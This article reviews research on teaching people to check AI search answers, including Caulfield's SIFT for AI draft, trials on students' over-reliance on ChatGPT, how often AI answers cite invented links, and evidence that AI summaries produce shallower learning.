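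Students' ratings of their own skills and attitudes had almost no relationship with their scores, which supports the earlier case against measuring literacy with questionnaires.

A second trial found no benefit. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. Reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't significantly reduce that share, and it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

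Practice may explain why only one lesson changed behaviour, since the French students rehearsed what to do while the others only read about it. But the trials also measured different things. Clerc and colleagues did not plant false answers or teach students to check facts against outside sources, so their results don't show that the workshop reduced overreliance.

### SIFT for AI

Caulfield is now revising SIFT for people who search with AI. The table compares the four moves in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) with those in the new draft.

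| | Original SIFT | SIFT for AI |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stop | Stop and get it in: give the claim to the AI system without worrying about the wording |
| I | Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence: ask follow-up questions about the evidence |
| F | Find better coverage | Find better sources: ask for sources that suit the purpose, and about any that are unfamiliar |
| T | Trace the original context | Track it down: open the cited pages and check that the system presented them accurately |

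In a search engine, looking for other sources and looking for what people say about a claim are nearly the same activity. In an AI system they are separate, because a user can read about a dispute without opening any source. The draft therefore has one move for the claim and another for the sources. Only the last move takes the user out of the chat.

Caulfield describes this as a draft that he would like to test in classrooms. The evidence for lateral reading doesn't necessarily apply to the draft, because the trials taught students to leave a page immediately.

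### One claim through two prompts

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield starts with a social media post claiming that Bowlero, a company that owns bowling alleys, buys up family-run alleys and drives out their leagues. The post connects this to *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life.

Caulfield first pastes the text of the post into AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The answer identifies the connection to Putnam but mostly repeats the post's argument. Caulfield doesn't read it, because he uses the first answer to give the system some context.

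The second prompt is "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" This time the answer presents a dispute. Critics accuse the company of favouring profitable parties over leagues, and fees do seem to rise in many places after a takeover. Supporters reply that alleys need the money, and that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 over a 36-week season.

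When Caulfield asked only the second question, without first pasting in the post, the answer was closer to advice on whether to go bowling at Bowlero, because the prompt no longer included the argument he wanted to examine.

The second answer still needs checking. It compares an alley's revenue for a whole Saturday with revenue from what seems to be a single league, and an alley can host many leagues. Caulfield also notices that many of the citations lead to Reddit. If he were only curious, he would stop there, but before sharing the claim he would look for better sources and trace the $60,000 figure. Someone deciding whether to take a supplement with blood pressure tablets would have even more reason to look for better sources and trace claims to their origin.

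### What a thousand tests can show

The advice to ask a follow-up comes from Caulfield's work on Super Searchers, a SIFT-based Google course on evaluating online information. In the summer of 2025, Google paid him to help extend the course to AI Mode. He ran more than a thousand tests to find the simplest step that would improve the answers, and scored the answers with an automatic grader he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved answers on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?" Questions about evidence worked best for his purposes.

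With that many tests, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the improvement was in the grader's score, which may not reflect accuracy. If the grader gives marks for covering both sides, answers to a prompt that asks for both sides will score well almost by definition. Automatic graders can also favour longer answers, and a second answer has more material to draw on. Caulfield's post gives no scores, marking criteria or comparison with human graders.

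Experts could settle some of this by marking both responses to questions whose correct answers are known, without knowing which response came first. Comparing the two turns with a single, more detailed prompt would show whether the second turn itself matters or only the information it adds. The tests also didn't involve ordinary users. When Kim and colleagues suggested follow-up questions to ChatGPT users, the questions rarely changed the answers people gave.

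Individual cases do show that a first answer can be badly wrong. In *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers*, Caulfield asked whether the snow in *The Wizard of Oz* was asbestos. The first round of searching made this look almost certain, but a second round, with instructions to look for conflicting sources, found evidence that it may have been crushed gypsum. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025) describes a photo supposedly of the wartime pilot Shirley Slade, which AI Mode usually identified as fake but sometimes accepted as real. When asked for the evidence on both sides, it started out undecided and then concluded that the photo was fake.

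Caulfield thinks platforms should nudge users to ask such follow-ups. A button marked "Evidence for and against" would be easy to add to an AI overview, but it could create false balance on a settled question.

Caulfield describes the Super Searchers update as "a bit of a bolt-on" compared with his newer draft. His tests measured AI Mode's answers, so they don't show whether people who take the course search better. Google also has a commercial interest in a course that encourages people to ask its product another question, though Caulfield says Google's funding did not influence his approach.

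### The case for checking sources later

The original SIFT method has people investigate a source early. Caulfield now thinks this often wastes time, because whoever passes on a claim is rarely its original source. He compares it to receiving a leaflet about oil company profits and questioning the mail carrier about economics.

His evidence comes from posts about the October 7 attack on Israel in 2023. Over three days, the six news organisations with the most subscribers received 112 million views on Twitter for 298 posts. Seven accounts with no traditional website, which mostly shared unsourced information, received 1.6 billion views for 1,834 posts. That is about 14 times as many views in total but only a little over twice as many per post, since the seven accounts posted about six times as often. Most of this material had no publisher that readers could look up, so it was natural to start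 by checking the claim.

Caulfield's second reason concerns search. His example in *Look before you leap* is whether vitamin K helps with eczema. An ordinary results page mixes research papers, blogs and shops, and a hurried reader can mistake a shop for a medical site. With AI search, the reader can sort the sources before opening any of them, by asking for a table of opinions from reputable medical associations and eczema experts, with links.

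In an exchange with Caulfield, a science educator reasonably objected that scientific evidence is often too complex for students to follow, so looking up the source was an easier place to start. Caulfield agrees that the source lessons were the easiest and built students' confidence. But he replies that students can use the later moves in any order, and that asking for good sources can weed out many of the bad ones.

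That reply depends on which sources the system treats as reputable. A student who leaves a website can compare several independent descriptions of it, while a table in a chat contains one system's selection. The order of the moves matters less than whether the student eventually checks a source outside the chat.

### Using AI to check AI

Three of the four new moves take place inside an AI system, so one objection is that the system is checking itself. If its index lacks a reliable page on the subject, a follow-up may return the same poor material in a more balanced tone. A system can also give explanations that support its own mistakes, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people who relied on an AI's explanation missed most of the errors.

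Asking a follow-up question that triggers a new search is safer than only asking for reassurance, because the search can bring in new evidence. For example, when Caulfield asked whether the chocolate industry had funded a study of chocolate, the system found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement. The student can then read that statement in the paper itself.

AI models can also invent links, and a quick check can miss them. In Panke's interview *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, Caulfield describes testing a long fact-checking prompt on Google's Gemini 2.5 by opening every link. The links were fine until around the tenth or eleventh, so he would have recommended Gemini if he had checked only the first few.

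Suppose an answer has 20 links and four of the last ten are invented. Someone who opens the first three will find nothing wrong. Someone who opens three at random has a 51% chance of finding at least one invented link:

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18) = 0.51

Opening the link behind the most important claim is better still. Caulfield recommends something close to this as his last move, advising users to "get out of the LLM to check the LLM". But users reach this step last, when the answer may already seem complete, and most people in the experiments on citations never opened a source.

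### Who does the thinking

Teachers may also worry that students who ask AI for the evidence on both sides no longer think for themselves. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield responds with a class exercise about a study that supposedly shows chocolate improves memory. Students follow the links from a news story to the original paper and find that its highlights mention flavanols, a group of plant compounds, and not chocolate. Each student then writes down the exact claim to test and asks the AI for a table of evidence, rebuttals and ratings of strength. The students compare their tables and discuss which evidence they find convincing.

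He argues that beginners don't know enough to come up with the right questions about a study, so the table gives them a map to explore. With practice and a teacher's guidance, he expects them to learn to do this alone.

Wider research on AI and learning gives this argument partial support. In a Stanford review that Education Week reported, students tended to learn more from AI that explained things or gave them practice than from AI that did their work, but neither use always helped. The table in Caulfield's exercise does some of each. It explains what the evidence is, but it also rates its strength, which is the judgement students are supposed to be learning. A teacher could leave the ratings out of the prompt and have students fill them in.

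### What people keep without the tool

Some search skills last after the help that taught them is gone. In *Measuring improvement in user search performance resulting from optimal search tips*, Moraveji and colleagues (2011) showed people tips about search engine features alongside tasks those features suited. About a week later, without the tips, these people still searched more efficiently than a control group. This result may not extend to verifying claims, because remembering that a feature exists is easier than judging a source, and the researchers had matched each tip to its task.

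People in Bateman and colleagues' five-week Search Dashboard study could consult the dashboard throughout, so the study is better evidence that regular feedback changes habits than that the new habits last once the feedback stops.

People may also retain less of what they read when AI summarises it for them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, who researched a topic with either web links or AI summaries and then wrote advice for a friend. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that people who used summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original.

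One experiment gave 1,979 people the same information about planting a vegetable garden, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. The difference remained, so ChatGPT finding poorer material can't explain all of it. An experiment comparing ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews had a similar outcome. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't remove the difference either. Only about a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*.

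"Shallower" here refers mainly to people's own reports and the advice they wrote, not to a test of what they knew. Shorter advice could mean that people put less effort into writing. Summaries would also make advice more alike even if people learned just as much, because everyone in that group read the same text while the others could choose among pages. Participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so people with a personal stake might read more carefully.

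Even so, the experiments point to a problem for teaching. People who read several pages practise comparing them, even if they aren't trying to learn how. If AI summaries replace that reading, courses will have to provide the practice that students used to get from searching, and students will have fewer chances to use the skill afterwards.

### What official frameworks expect

International bodies have begun to include these skills in their plans for schools. Checking answers is a small part of UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students* (2024), which lists 12 competencies under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Students progress from understanding to applying to creating.

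The OECD and European Commission's draft AI literacy framework for schools (2025) comes closer to everyday search. It divides AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence under engaging with AI is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output, which is close to what Clerc and colleagues measured.

ACRL published separate AI competencies for library workers in 2025, while its revised 2026 Framework treats AI as part of information literacy in general.

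These documents describe the skills people should have but don't measure how many people have them. The OECD plans to measure this in 2029 through an assessment of media and AI literacy in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. Students will use simulated versions of the internet, social media and generative AI tools. This should reveal more than a questionnaire, given how poorly self-ratings predicted performance in France. But the students will know they are being assessed, and the trials of lasting effects suggest that the harder part is remembering to check months later without being asked.
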